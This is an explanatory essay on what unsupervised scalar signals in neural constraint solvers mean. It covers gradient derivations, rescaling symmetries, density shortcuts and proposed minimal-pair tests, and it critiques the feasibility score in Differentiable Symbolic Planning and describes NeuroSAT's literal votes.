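# What scalar signals in neural reasoners mean when no one labelled them

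## How a signal without its own labels is trained, and what it means to read it

A constraint problem asks whether anything can meet a list of conditions all at once. Such problems are common in route planning, scheduling and circuit checking, and computer scientists have long solved them with search programs whose every step a person can follow. More recently, researchers have also trained neural networks on labelled examples to give the yes-or-no answer directly. Some of these networks compute a single number on the way to the answer, for the whole problem or for each part of it, and the labels don't specify what that number should be. After training, the number is often high for problems that have a solution and low for problems that have none. Whether it should be called feasibility or confidence depends on how training shaped it and on what else could have produced the same pattern.

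### Two small problems

In the grids below, S is the start, G the goal and # a blocked cell. A move goes one cell up, down, left or right.

```
S . .        S . .
# # #        # # .
. . G        # . G
```

The grid on the left is infeasible, meaning that no solution meets all the constraints, because every route from the top row to the bottom row crosses a blocked cell. The grid on the right is feasible because a traveller can go along the top row, down through the gap and on to the goal.

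The other standard example is a logical formula over variables that are each true or false, such as (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or C). Setting A and C to true and B to false makes all three clauses true, so the formula is satisfiable, which is the term for feasible in this setting. If we add the clause (not C), then C must be false. The second clause then forces A to be false and the third forces B to be false, so the first clause fails and the longer formula is unsatisfiable.

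Each of these answers came with a certificate, a proof that anyone can check. The certificates were a path and an assignment for the feasible cases, and a complete wall and a short refutation for the infeasible ones. A network that outputs 0.97 for "feasible" supplies no certificate, which is one reason people look inside it for something more informative.

### The gradient that reaches the signal

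Many of these networks are message-passing networks, which represent the problem as a graph and repeatedly update each node's state from the states of its neighbours. Suppose some network computes a scalar signal s for each problem, a single number that is not its final answer. A classifier maps s, usually along with other activations, to a logit z, and the sigmoid function turns z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) that the problem is feasible. The label y is 1 for feasible problems and 0 for infeasible ones.

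Training compares p with y by means of the cross-entropy loss:

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

In an example from the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression*, a forecast of p = 0.70 has a loss of about 0.36 if the label is 1 and about 1.2 if the label is 0. The loss contains no target for the signal s, so training shapes s only through its effect on p. This is called indirect supervision.

The chain rule gives the pressure on s. Differentiating the loss by p, and then p by z, yields

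∂L/∂p = (p − y) / (p(1 − p)) and ∂p/∂z = p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) cancels in the product, which leaves ∂L/∂z = p − y. One more step reaches the signal:

∂L/∂s = (p − y) · ∂z/∂s

In the simplest classifier, z = ws + c, ∂z/∂s is the weight w. On a feasible problem p − 1 is negative, so gradient descent, which moves against the gradient, pushes s in the direction of w's sign. On an infeasible problem p − 0 is positive, and the push goes the other way. With w = 0.5, c = 0 and s = 0 on both problems, p is 0.5 for each, and the gradients are −0.25 and +0.25. If s were free to move, a step of size 1 would move it to +0.25 on the feasible problem and −0.25 on the infeasible one. The pushes shrink as p approaches y but never quite reach zero, so the size of the gap between the two values of s depends partly on how long training lasted.

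This derivation doesn't depend on the variable's name, so calling s "temperature" would produce the same gradients and the same gap. We should therefore expect a number that feeds a classifier to show class separation, a difference between its distributions on the two classes. Oruganti (2026), in *Differentiable Symbolic Planning*, reported this pattern for a score described as having learned feasibility.

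In ordinary logistic regression, a person chooses the input features and training adjusts only their weights, each with gradient (p − y) times the feature's value. Here training also changes the feature, s, but it cannot set s independently for each problem, because the same upstream weights θ compute it for all of them. The gradient for those weights is (p − y) · w · ∂s/∂θ. An update that raises s on one feasible grid will usually raise it on similar infeasible grids as well. Training can separate the two classes only if the upstream network can compute some property that differs between them on average, and any such property is enough.

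We should therefore expect s to separate the two classes, but this isn't guaranteed. If the classifier's other inputs already bring p close to y, s receives little gradient. With a more complicated classifier, ∂z/∂s can also be positive on some problems and negative on others. The network may then rely heavily on s even though the average of s is the same in both classes. So a missing gap is weak evidence that a signal does nothing, and finding a gap is also weak evidence about what the signal stands for.

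### Sign, zero and scale

Someone who sees a signal average +4 on feasible problems and −2 on infeasible ones will naturally take plus to mean yes, minus to mean no, and zero to mean undecided. None of these readings follows. Replace s by s′ = as + b, with a any number except zero, and change the classifier to match:

w′ = w/a and c′ = c − wb/a

Then w′s′ + c′ = ws + wb/a + c − wb/a = ws + c, which is the old logit. Suppose the old classifier was z = 2s − 1. With a = −10 and b = 300, the feasible average changes from +4 to 260 and the infeasible average from −2 to 320, so both are now positive and their order is reversed. The new classifier, z = −0.2s′ + 59, gives the same logits as before, 7 for the feasible average and −5 for the infeasible one. If a linear layer computes s, multiplying its weights and bias by a and then adding b to the bias makes it compute s′ instead. The two networks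 give the same output for every possible input, so no test of their outputs can favour one version of the signal over the other.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, give the general form for layers of any width, in which an invertible matrix replaces *a* and its inverse goes into the next layer. *Flat oceans* (2026) uses the term parameter symmetry for any invertible change of the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. The architecture determines which symmetries exist. Zhao and colleagues show that a ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, permits only positive rescaling, and that a tanh unit, which squeezes values into the range between −1 and 1, permits only a flip of sign. A tanh signal therefore has a fixed range and an arbitrary sign. The range comes from the designer's choice of tanh, not from anything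 the network learned about feasibility.

A penalty on large weights, often added to the loss, can give equivalent networks with different signal scales different losses. But flipping the signal's sign doesn't change the penalty, and the scale that minimises it depends on the weights, not on the problems.

After the change, the signal still puts problems in the same order, or in exactly the reverse order, and the ratio between two gaps in its values stays the same. There is still a value at which the classifier switches from no to yes. It was −c/w in the old version, and it changes along with the signal's other values. This value depends on both the signal and the classifier, so a report that gives the signal's averages without the classifier's weights leaves out information readers need to interpret them.

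### What a semantic claim adds

Saying that a signal separates two classes only describes data already collected. A semantic claim says that the signal tracks a named quantity, even where the class label doesn't predict that quantity. It therefore also predicts values that nobody has measured yet.

Suppose a signal is said to track how badly a formula violates its constraints, measured as the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Every satisfiable formula scores 0. Some unsatisfiable formulas score 1 and others 5, although they all have the same label. A signal can therefore separate satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas without tracking violation, which would require it to distinguish a score of 1 from a score of 5. Similarly, a signal that tracks path length must distinguish between solvable grids with different path lengths.

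Feasibility is the label, so the two can never differ, but feasibility can differ from correlates that are easier to compute. Claiming that s tracks feasibility therefore means predicting that s will follow the label on problems where every such correlate points the other way or gives no information, including problems unlike those in the training data.

The underlying problem is identifiability, or whether the training objective and the data determine what an internal variable stands for rather than leaving several readings equally good. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls an explanation identifiable if it is the only valid one under fixed standards of validity. The rescaling argument already showed that infinitely many signals can be equally good, but those signals differ only in their units. The problem is more serious when two readings name different properties of the world.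 Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

### A score that counts obstacles

Suppose a data set has 1,000 grids of 100 cells each. Half of the grids have 30 blocked cells, and 450 of these 500 are solvable. The other half have 50 blocked cells, and only 50 of them are solvable. Let the signal s be 40 minus the number of blocked cells. It is +10 on every sparse grid and −10 on every dense one, and it contains no information about where the blocked cells are.

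Across the data set, the solvable grids average (450 × 10 − 50 × 10)/500 = +8, and the unsolvable ones average −8. A common summary of such a gap is the AUC, the probability that a random member of one class has a higher signal value than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation. A random solvable grid has a higher value than a random unsolvable one when the first is sparse and the second is dense, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They tie with probability 0.18, so the AUC is 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

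| Grids compared | Solvable | Unsolvable | Mean signal, solvable | Mean signal, unsolvable | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 500 | 500 | +8 | −8 | 0.90 |
| 30 blocked cells | 450 | 50 | +10 | +10 | 0.50 |
| 50 blocked cells | 50 | 450 | −10 | −10 | 0.50 |

The separation disappears when the number of obstacles is held fixed. Someone who looked only at the first row could have concluded that the signal was a feasibility score with values symmetric around zero.

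Training could also come close to stalling here. The best classifier on top of this signal has w ≈ 0.22 and c = 0, which gives p = 0.9 on sparse grids and 0.1 on dense ones. On the sparse grids, the gradients with respect to the logit then sum to 450 × (0.9 − 1) + 50 × 0.9 = 0, and those on the dense grids also sum to zero. The average loss has fallen to 0.33, from 0.69 for always guessing one half. The remaining gradient can only train the network to distinguish grids with equal numbers of obstacles, which is the hard part of the task. Whether the network learns this depends on its capacity and on the data.

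Removing an obstacle can never destroy a path, so solvable grids will have a lower obstacle density on average in almost any collection that nobody has deliberately balanced. On large random square grids, a connected region that spans the grid appears abruptly once about 59% of the cells are open. A property like obstacle density is called a shortcut when it correlates with the label in the training data and a network uses it instead of the intended property.

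In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that a trained network used the number of rules in a problem, the logical counterpart of density, to predict the answer. They gave the language model BERT small sets of facts and if-then rules and trained it to decide whether a given statement follows. Extra rules can never undo a proof, so problems with more rules are more often provable. In their data, the statement followed in 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80. They then built a balanced version of the data in which, for up to 80 rules, the number of rules no longer predicted the answer. On problems that needed six steps of reasoning, the most in the test, the original model's accuracy fell from 95.5% on the original data to 88.3% on the balanced data. A model trained on the balanced data reached 94.4% on the same balanced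 test.

That is clear evidence of a shortcut, but the model relied on it only partly, since a model using only the rule count would have dropped to about 50%. After balancing, accuracy on six-step problems generated by a different procedure rose only from 57.3% to 68.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to other statistical features, which they think are too numerous to remove. In their original data, 90.8% of the answers were positive when the number of facts was fixed at 15. Fixing the average rule length and the number of rules as well raised this to 99.1%, and balancing even that one combination would take at least 55.6 times as much raw data. Holding density fixed therefore still leaves other features that vary with the label.

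The training data can determine whether a network learns the shortcut or the correct algorithm. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can compute which nodes of a graph are connected as long as the graph's diameter, the longest of its shortest paths, is at most 3 to the power L. Training graphs within that limit drove the model towards the correct algorithm, while graphs with larger diameters drove it towards a heuristic based on each node's degree, the number of edges it has, a local count much like density.

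### The tests, and the questions they answer

Apart from AUC, which measures how well a signal ranks one class above the other, researchers rely mainly on four tests. The obstacle-counting score is useful for trying them out because we know the right verdict.

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's internal activations, which tests whether the property can be recovered from them. A probe for solvability, given only the obstacle score, would be right on 90% of the grids. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, such a result justifies saying that the property is decodable, but not that the network represents or computes it. Probing for rival properties is more revealing. A probe for the number of obstacles would be right every time from the same score.

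Ablation tests whether a network depends on a component by removing or disabling it. Setting the obstacle score to 0 on every grid moves p to 0.5 and lowers accuracy from 90% to chance. The drop would be just as large if the score did follow paths. Researchers also use "ablation" to mean training a new network without the component, which instead tests whether that kind of network can learn the task without it.

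In an activation intervention the experimenter sets an internal value by hand during a run and observes the effect on the output. The question it answers is whether, and in which direction, the output follows the value. Raise the score from −10 to +10 on a dense grid and p climbs from 0.1 to 0.9. This establishes that the signal steers the answer, which is more than a probe can do, but what the signal responds to in the input is left open. So the obstacle score passes this test as well. (Probes and causal analyses can, besides, return plausible findings on networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) documents.)

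A minimal pair tests whether the score responds to the property of interest. It consists of two inputs that differ by one small change, which flips that property and leaves nearly everything else the same. The two grids at the beginning are such a pair. Both have three blocked cells out of nine, but moving one obstacle from the right end of the middle row to the bottom left corner opens a path. A score that tracks feasibility must therefore give the grids different values, while one that counts obstacles gives them the same value.

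A whole data set can follow the same principle. *Chain-of-Sketch* (Lotfi, Fini and colleagues, 2024) tests whether vision models can tell from a picture if a graph is connected. Each graph has 2n nodes and 2n edges, which form either one large cycle or two cycles of half the size. Every node has exactly two edges, so neither density nor the degree heuristic helps. Without intermediate training targets, a standard vision model that started from random weights could not learn even simple instances.

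Still, a minimal pair rules out only rival explanations based on features its two members share. In the small grids, the middle row has three blocked cells in the left grid and two in the right one, so a score that only checked whether the middle row was full would pass.

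## The feasibility score in Differentiable Symbolic Planning

Oruganti's architecture for Differentiable Symbolic Planning (DSP) includes a feasibility score that has no target in the training data. The score averages +18.0 on feasible cases and −13.5 on infeasible ones, and Oruganti describes this gap as "interpretable semantics" that emerged without supervision. Training on the final answer tends to produce a gap whatever the score represents, so the gap alone can't support that description. The paper's equations and figures allow several further checks without new experiments.

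### From cells to a single score

The DSP module is part of a message-passing network that Oruganti calls the Universal Cognitive Kernel. Each node, such as a grid cell, has a state h, a list of 64 numbers. Graph attention updates h by mixing in the neighbours' states, with weights that depend on the states. Each node also has a single number φ (lower-case phi), the feasibility channel, which Oruganti describes as evidence about whether the constraints hold at that node. The network clamps φ between −6 and 6.

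Φ (capital phi) is the score for the whole problem. It starts at zero and changes over four steps, each of which goes as follows:

1. Graph attention updates the node states.
2. The network revises φ at every node and clamps it.
3. From a summary that includes the average of the node states, the network computes a score for each of 12 "rules", and a function called sparsemax turns these scores into weights.
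4. Each rule makes a contribution, which tanh squeezes into the range between −1 and 1, and the weighted sum of the contributions goes into Φ.

If α_k is the weight of rule k and g_k its contribution, the last step is

Φ(t+1) = Φ(t) + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + α₁₂g₁₂

After the fourth step, a classifier takes Φ as an input and gives the probability that the problem is feasible. The loss compares only this probability with a label.

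A rule in DSP is a learned vector, and nothing in training ties it to a constraint a person could write down, such as "a move must end on an open cell". The symbolic part of the design is the selection of rules, which uses sparsemax. Martins and Astudillo proposed this function in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* (2016) as an alternative to softmax, the usual way to turn scores into weights. Both functions give nonnegative weights that sum to one, but only sparsemax can give a weight of exactly zero, and it often does. It subtracts a threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining weights sum to one.

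If three rules score 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.55 and the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. Softmax would give 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. If the rules' contributions are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.9, Φ changes by 0.65 × 0.8 − 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.38. The third rule has the largest contribution but no effect on Φ, and it receives no gradient through Φ from this step. The network can therefore give a rule a weight of exactly zero and still train by gradient descent.

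### What the network achieves

For each of three tasks, Oruganti trained the network on 10,000 small problems and tested it on 2,000 larger ones.

| Task | Training problems | Test problems | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8×8 grids | 16×16 grids | 97.4% |
| Satisfiability (SAT) | 10 variables | 20 variables | 96.4% |
| Graph reachability | 12 nodes | 30 nodes | 82.7% |

The planning result is the most impressive of the three. The classifier reached 97.4% accuracy on test grids with four times as many cells as the training grids, while ablated baselines reached only 59.7%. With 2,000 test problems, the sampling error on 97.4% is below one percentage point, so luck in drawing the test set can't explain the difference. Accuracy is also fairly even across the two classes. The classifier was right on 94.8% of infeasible grids, and if half the test grids were infeasible, it must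 have been right on almost all the feasible ones. Oruganti reports that standard neural approaches do much worse on one class than on the other.

Oruganti also says that the polarity of Φ depends on the task, which agrees with the argument about signs in the previous section. A positive Φ therefore does not mean "feasible" in general. The claim is now only that, within one task and one trained network, Φ either rises or falls with feasibility.

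### A score too large for its equations

The printed equations keep Φ between −4 and 4, because it starts at zero and changes four times, each time by a weighted average of contributions between −1 and 1. Oruganti reports averages of +18.0 and −13.5, both far outside this range. The reported standard deviations, 6.4 for feasible cases and 15.9 for infeasible ones, are also too large, since values within an interval of width 8 can't have a standard deviation above 4.

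A different starting value would not explain this, because it would shift every Φ by the same amount, and the two averages are 31.5 apart while the interval is only 8 wide. The figures can't be averages of φ over the nodes either, since the clamp keeps φ within 6. More steps could produce an average of 18, but it would take at least 19, and the paper lists four for all its experiments.

The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, and other explanations remain possible. The code may leave out the tanh or use weights that don't sum to one. It may add up contributions over the nodes, since an average of 0.07 from each of the 256 cells in a 16×16 grid would give about 18. The figures could also describe Φ multiplied by a learned weight. That weight would have to be at least 5.2, because the mean and standard deviation of the infeasible cases imply that some values have a magnitude of at least 20.9.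 Or the figures could describe another variable, such as the classifier's logit.

How much this matters depends on which explanation is right. If Φ was multiplied by a fixed positive number, only its units changed, and every comparison between problems would still hold. If Φ is a sum over cells, an average of +18 on 16×16 grids would correspond to about +4.5 on similar 8×8 grids, so the size of Φ would partly reflect the size of the grid. If the statistics describe a different variable, they aren't evidence about Φ. Anyone with the code could quickly check by printing Φ after each step for a few grids of both sizes.

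### How much the two classes overlap

The average Φ is negative for infeasible cases and positive for feasible ones, but the standard deviations suggest that many infeasible cases have a positive Φ. If the printed figures are correct and Φ is normally distributed within each class, zero is 13.5/15.9 = 0.85 standard deviations above the infeasible average, so about 20% of infeasible cases have a positive Φ. Zero is 2.8 standard deviations below the feasible average, so only about one feasible case in 400 has a negative Φ.

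The difference between the scores of a random feasible case and a random infeasible one averages 31.5, with a standard deviation of √(6.4² + 15.9²) = 17.1. Under the same assumption, this difference is positive with probability 0.97, which is the AUC. This is a strong ranking, though the score in the previous section that only counted obstacles reached 0.90.

The classifier does better than Φ alone would. If the classes are equally common, the best single cut-off on Φ is about 6.3 rather than zero. It would classify 89% of infeasible cases and 97% of feasible ones correctly, for an average of 93%, compared with 97.4% for the classifier. A cut-off at 12.4 would match the classifier's 94.8% on infeasible cases but would also reject about 19% of the feasible ones. If the normal approximation is roughly right, and if the two sets of figures describe the same grids, the classifier must use information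 besides the final value of Φ.

That conclusion leans heavily on the normal approximation. Means and standard deviations alone allow anything from 0% to 58% of the infeasible cases to have a positive Φ. Consider two artificial distributions:

- In the first, 80% of infeasible cases have Φ = −5.55 and 20% have Φ = −45.3.
- In the second, 80% have Φ = −21.45 and 20% have Φ = +18.3.

Both distributions have a mean of −13.5 and a standard deviation of 15.9. In the first, every infeasible case scores below zero, so a cut-off at zero classifies them all correctly. In the second, a fifth of the infeasible cases score like typical feasible ones, which could happen if the network regularly missed one kind of blockage. A histogram of Φ would distinguish the two. It would be even more useful to look at the infeasible grids with the highest scores and see what they have in common.

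### What removing Φ shows

Oruganti's main evidence that the global score Φ matters comes from comparing networks with and without it. Without Φ, accuracy falls from 98% to 64% on 16×16 grids but hardly changes on 8×8 grids, the size used in training.

The network can learn to separate feasible from infeasible 8×8 grids without Φ, but Φ lets it carry the solution over to larger grids. A score that represents feasibility might well have this effect, but so might one that only keeps the classifier's inputs within the range it was trained on.

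If a classifier relies on averages over all cells, the start and goal have less influence in larger grids. They make up 2 of 64 cells in a small grid and 2 of 256 in a large one, so their share of any average falls by a factor of four. A cut-off that suits the small grids may then classify nearly all the large ones the same way. On a balanced test set, a network that accepted every feasible grid and rejected only 28% of the infeasible ones would score 64%. Oruganti's remark about standard networks collapsing on one class is consistent with this kind of failure but doesn't establish that it occurred.

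It would help to know the AUC of the network without Φ on 16×16 grids. If it stayed high, the network would still be ranking the grids well and would only need a new cut-off, so Φ's contribution would be calibration. An AUC near 0.5 would mean the network had lost the information needed to rank them.

Oruganti trained new networks without Φ. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary for some behaviour, but that description applies to removing a part from a trained network. In *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) observe that most ablations in deep learning are also done before training, usually to justify a design choice rather than to explain a network's internal structure.

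The two methods can rank components differently. In the original experiments on DETR, a network that finds objects in images, removing all the encoder blocks before training lowered precision by 3.9 points, and taking predictions from the first decoder block instead of the last lowered it by 8.2. Hütten and colleagues found that the encoder's attention was the most sensitive part of the trained network, though those results had led them to expect the decoder's. Setting half of the encoder's attention weights to zero lowered a measure of how well predicted boxes overlap the true ones by 39 points, more than the same damage did anywhere else. The measures differ, so the numbers aren't comparable, but the order of importance changed.

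*Beyond receptive fields* (Tian, 2026) directly compared removing parts of a trained network with training a new network without them, using networks that label every position of a genetic sequence. Removing certain blocks after training reduced accuracy 8.3 times as much as retraining without them on simulated genomes, and 16.1 times as much on real ones. The removal also cut a second route for information, through normalisation layers inside those blocks, which the retrained network could form again elsewhere. Setting Φ to a constant in Oruganti's trained network could therefore lower accuracy by much more or much less than 34 points. On 8×8 grids, it could lower accuracy a great deal even though retraining without Φ barely lowers it.

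A smaller problem with the comparison is that the paper's main results and its ablation study give different accuracies for the network without the DSP module. Unless these were different designs, something such as the random seed or the training settings must have varied between them, and the same variation could affect the 34-point difference. Repeated training runs would show by how much. Another useful test would be to train a network with a plainer global score in place of Φ, such as the average node state passed through a single tanh unit, with no φ and no rules. If that network also reached 98%, the benefit would come from having some bounded global number rather than from anything specific to feasibility.

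The ablation result, a gain of 34 points on larger problems, is a good reason to build the module, but it doesn't show what Φ responds to.

### Four steps and a long path

A path can span the whole grid, but each layer of graph attention passes information only between neighbouring cells. If each of the four steps contains one layer of attention, local information moves at most four cells. Bianchi (2026), in *Reachability is not enough*, gives the general result that if every route through a network crosses at most T edges of the graph, the output at a node can't depend on any input more than T edges away. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) uses the term under-reaching for a network too shallow for the distance a task requires, and notes that neither more parameters nor better training can fix this.

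The shortest route between opposite corners takes 14 moves on an 8×8 grid and 30 on a 16×16 grid. A corridor that winds back and forth through the larger grid can take more than 130. With four layers, cells halfway along a route can combine information from both ends only when the start and goal are at most eight moves apart. To cover a 30-move route this way, the network would need four layers of attention in each step.

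Φ can get information about the rest of the grid only from the average of the node states, which includes every cell. In Tian's experiments, a network whose convolutions reached only 9 positions had an accuracy of 0.967 on a synthetic task with sequences of 4,096 positions and long runs of the same label. The best possible accuracy was 0.976 with the whole sequence and about 0.55 with 9 positions. The network exceeded the 9-position limit by using statistics pooled over the sequence, which gave it roughly the proportion of positions in each class. An average over a grid can also carry global information, but the most readily available kind is the proportion of blocked cells, which is the density shortcut.

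The following pair shows what gets lost.

```
S . . . . . . . . G        S . . . . . . . . .
# # # # # # # # # #        # # # # # # # # # #
. . . . . . . . . .        . . . . . . . . . G
```

In the left grid, a traveller can walk along the top row to the goal. In the right grid, a wall separates S from G. After four layers, nothing from G can have reached the left half of either grid, because the nearest cell there is five columns away. Likewise, nothing from S can have reached the right half. Each cell in the left half therefore has the same surroundings in both grids, and each cell in the right half of one grid has the same surroundings as its top-to-bottom mirror image in the other.

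If the network receives no coordinates and treats up and down alike, the two grids produce the same collection of node states, and therefore the same averages, the same Φ and the same answer. Sending Φ back to the cells at each step wouldn't help, because both grids would receive the same number. Coordinates would distinguish the grids, because the average could then depend on which row G is in. The network would still have to work out from a 64-number summary whether the two rows are connected.

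Two things might explain how a network with such a short reach was right on 97.4% of large grids. The network may have more than one attention layer per step, or few of the test grids may require information from far away. On large random grids where well over 59% of the cells are open, one connected region contains most of the open cells and the rest lie mainly in small pockets. When S and G are disconnected in such a grid, it is usually because one of them is in a pocket, and four steps may be enough to detect the pocket's walls. A score that responded to small pockets around S and G could then separate the classes very well on grids of any size, without following any long path. How well the second explanation fits Oruganti's grids depends on how densely the generator placed obstacles.

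A network with enough layers to reach distant cells may still not use them. Bianchi trained several graph networks to copy a label from a marked source to a marked query node, at distances of 2 to 10 edges. Nearly all were at least 99.6% accurate at every distance in that range. Yet four that could reach 20 edges fell to about 20% at distance 15, which is chance level with five labels. When Bianchi moved the query back to within ten edges of the source in the same large graphs, the networks were right again, so the failures were caused by distance rather than graph size. The same check would work for Φ on 16×16 grids, by varying the distance between S and G while keeping the grid size fixed.

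A network can also do well on larger problems while using a method that depends on irrelevant details. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) studies a network trained to draw the path through 9×9 mazes. Given 3,000 iterations, the network solved every test maze up to 99×99. These mazes had no loops, and the start always had exactly one open neighbour. When the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Accuracy also dropped quickly once the mazes contained loops. The network's output matched that of dead-end filling, a method that blocks off dead ends until only the path is left, on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes. But dead-end filling would have solved some of the mazes where the network failed, so it only approximately describes what the network does.

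That network solved a harder task than Oruganti's because it had to draw the path, not just predict whether one exists. It also had hundreds of times as many iterations to pass information across the maze. If its success on larger mazes doesn't prove that it learned a general method, then success on 16×16 grids after four steps is even weaker evidence. Models trained to predict reachability in general graphs can similarly count each node's edges instead of finding paths. Ye and colleagues trained transformers that were almost perfect on random graphs but almost always wrong on graphs made of two separate chains.

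### Experiments that would decide the matter

Φ could represent feasibility, obstacle density, the presence of small pockets around S or G, or something else. These interpretations agree on most random grids, so the useful tests are grids where they disagree.

The simplest way to build one is with a wall that has a single gap. The wall should cross the whole 16×16 grid between S and G, and the gap should be at least five cells from both. An experimenter then closes the gap with an obstacle moved from a cell where it didn't affect feasibility, which keeps the obstacle density constant. This makes the feasible grid infeasible without changing the surroundings of S and G.

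This test needs a control, because Φ might respond to any gap in a wall. The control starts from a wall with two gaps, far apart, and closes one of them. The local change is the same as before, but the grid remains feasible. If Φ follows feasibility, it should barely move when one of the two gaps closes and fall sharply when the last one does. A score that averages local evidence would tend to fall by a similar amount each time. Two further changes help separate the other readings. In the table, a high Φ means feasible, and the directions would reverse for a network where a low Φ does.

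| Change to the grid | If Φ follows feasibility | If Φ follows density | If Φ follows pockets near S or G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the only gap in a distant wall, same number of obstacles | Falls | No change | No change |
| Close one of two gaps, same number of obstacles | No change | No change | No change |
| Wall S into a small pocket, same number of obstacles | Falls | No change | Falls |
| Remove obstacles but leave S and G disconnected | Stays low | Rises | No change |

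The test compares two versions of the same grid, so the wide spread of Φ across different grids doesn't obscure the result. A few hundred pairs would be enough to estimate how often Φ moves in the right direction. The test could also vary the gap's distance from S and G. If Φ stopped responding when the gap was more than four cells away, that would suggest the limit on local information was the cause.

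A broader check of the same kind is to compute the AUC of Φ among grids with equal numbers of obstacles. If it fell to about 0.5, as it did for the obstacle-counting score, Φ would be tracking little besides density. If it stayed high, a stricter check could also match the surroundings of S and G. Bianchi did something similar with molecules, pairing atoms whose surroundings were indistinguishable within two, three or four bonds and testing whether a network could identify the atom with the larger charge. The best network was right 69% of the time when given the complete molecules and 50% when given only the matched surroundings. For Φ, each pair would consist of a feasible and an infeasible grid with equal density and identical cells within four moves of S and G.

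Training the network again from several random seeds would show whether Φ measures the same property each time. Comparing how two networks rank grids within a single class, after reversing the sign of Φ where necessary, is better than correlating their Φ values over all test grids. With the reported means and standard deviations and equal numbers in each class, the gap between the classes would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.63 over all grids. If the networks rank the infeasible grids in much the same order, Φ measures some property of the grid beyond the label, though this could be a shortcut that every network learns. If the rankings are unrelated, the scores share only the label, and any more specific interpretation of Φ applies to only one training run.

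Setting Φ by hand would show how the classifier uses it. Deleting Φ tests only one value, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a single deletion can't distinguish a component that switches on at a threshold from one that responds in proportion. An experimenter should hold each grid fixed, sweep Φ across the full range the code produces, and record the classifier's answer at each value. If the answer changes at about the same Φ on every grid, the classifier has something like a general threshold. If it never changes on some grids, the classifier's other inputs decide those cases.

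The gap experiment provides suitable values for such an intervention. The experimenter can run the network on the grid with the closed gap but insert the Φ from the open version just before the classifier. If the answer changes from infeasible to feasible, Φ carries the information about the gap to the output, which neither the comparison of Φ values nor the sweep could establish alone. Making the same swap after the first step would test whether later steps correct Φ. Each step adds to the previous Φ, so the inserted difference will persist unless later steps push Φ back towards its original value. If they do, the network is getting its information about the gap from the node states at each step.

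The node scores φ offer the most detailed comparison, because a simple search can provide the correct answer for every cell. The search starts at S and marks its open neighbours, then their open neighbours, and so on until it has marked every reachable cell. If φ represents progress towards a path, it should differ between reachable and unreachable open cells on the same grid, including cells on either side of a distant wall. Open cells with many open neighbours are more likely to be reachable, so the test should compare cells with the same number of open neighbours and report the results by distance from S. With one attention layer per step, φ could follow the search for its first four moves at most. Any agreement further out would have to come from how open the surrounding cells are or from global averages.

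## Literal votes and embeddings in the SAT network NeuroSAT

The DSP network outputs a probability but no path or wall that would prove its answer, so it is hard to tell what its score responds to. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) trained an older message-passing network, NeuroSAT, to predict whether a logical formula is satisfiable. They found that its internal states often contained a satisfying assignment, which can be checked against the formula. NeuroSAT also computes a scalar signal for each variable and each negated variable, but these signals were a poor guide to the assignment.

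### One vote per literal

A literal is a variable or its negation, so a formula with n variables has 2n literals. NeuroSAT represents a formula as a graph with one node for each literal and one for each clause. One kind of edge joins each clause to its literals, and another joins each literal to its negation. The graph for (A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or C) therefore has six literal nodes and three clause nodes.

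Each node has an embedding, a list of 128 numbers. All literals start with the same embedding, and all clauses start with another. Each iteration then has two stages:

1. Every clause adds up messages from its literals and updates its embedding.
2. Every literal adds up messages from its clauses, combines them with the embedding of its negation, and updates its own embedding.

The network uses the same weights at every iteration, so it can run for any number of iterations on a formula of any size. Selsam and colleagues used 26 iterations in training. After the last one, a small network turns each literal's embedding into a single number v, the literal's vote. The average of the votes is the logit:

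z = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v₂ₙ) / 2n

As before, the loss compares the resulting probability p with the label y, which is one bit for the whole formula. The chain rule gives the pressure on each vote:

∂L/∂vᵢ = (p − y) / 2n

In a formula with 40 variables, the loss gradient with respect to each of the 80 votes is (p − y)/80. It is the same whether a literal is true or false in a solution, so it provides no direct information about which literals are true.

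The average vote goes straight into the sigmoid, so it has a fixed sign and a fixed zero, unlike the score Φ in DSP. A positive average always means that p is above one half. Individual votes have no fixed sign or zero because the loss constrains only their average. If one vote rises by 5 and another falls by 5, the logit stays the same.

### Training pairs that differ in one literal

Selsam and colleagues designed their training data to rule out shortcuts. Their generator adds random clauses, with about four literals each, until a conventional solver finds that the formula has become unsatisfiable. It then negates one literal in the last clause, which always makes the formula satisfiable again. Every assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses makes all the literals in the last clause false, so negating any one of them makes that clause true.

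The two formulas differ only in whether one literal is negated, so they have the same number of clauses, the same clause lengths and the same variables in the same places. With 40 variables, each formula has almost 200 clauses and roughly a thousand literals. A recurrent network that received the clauses as a plain sequence couldn't get above 50% accuracy, even on its own training set.

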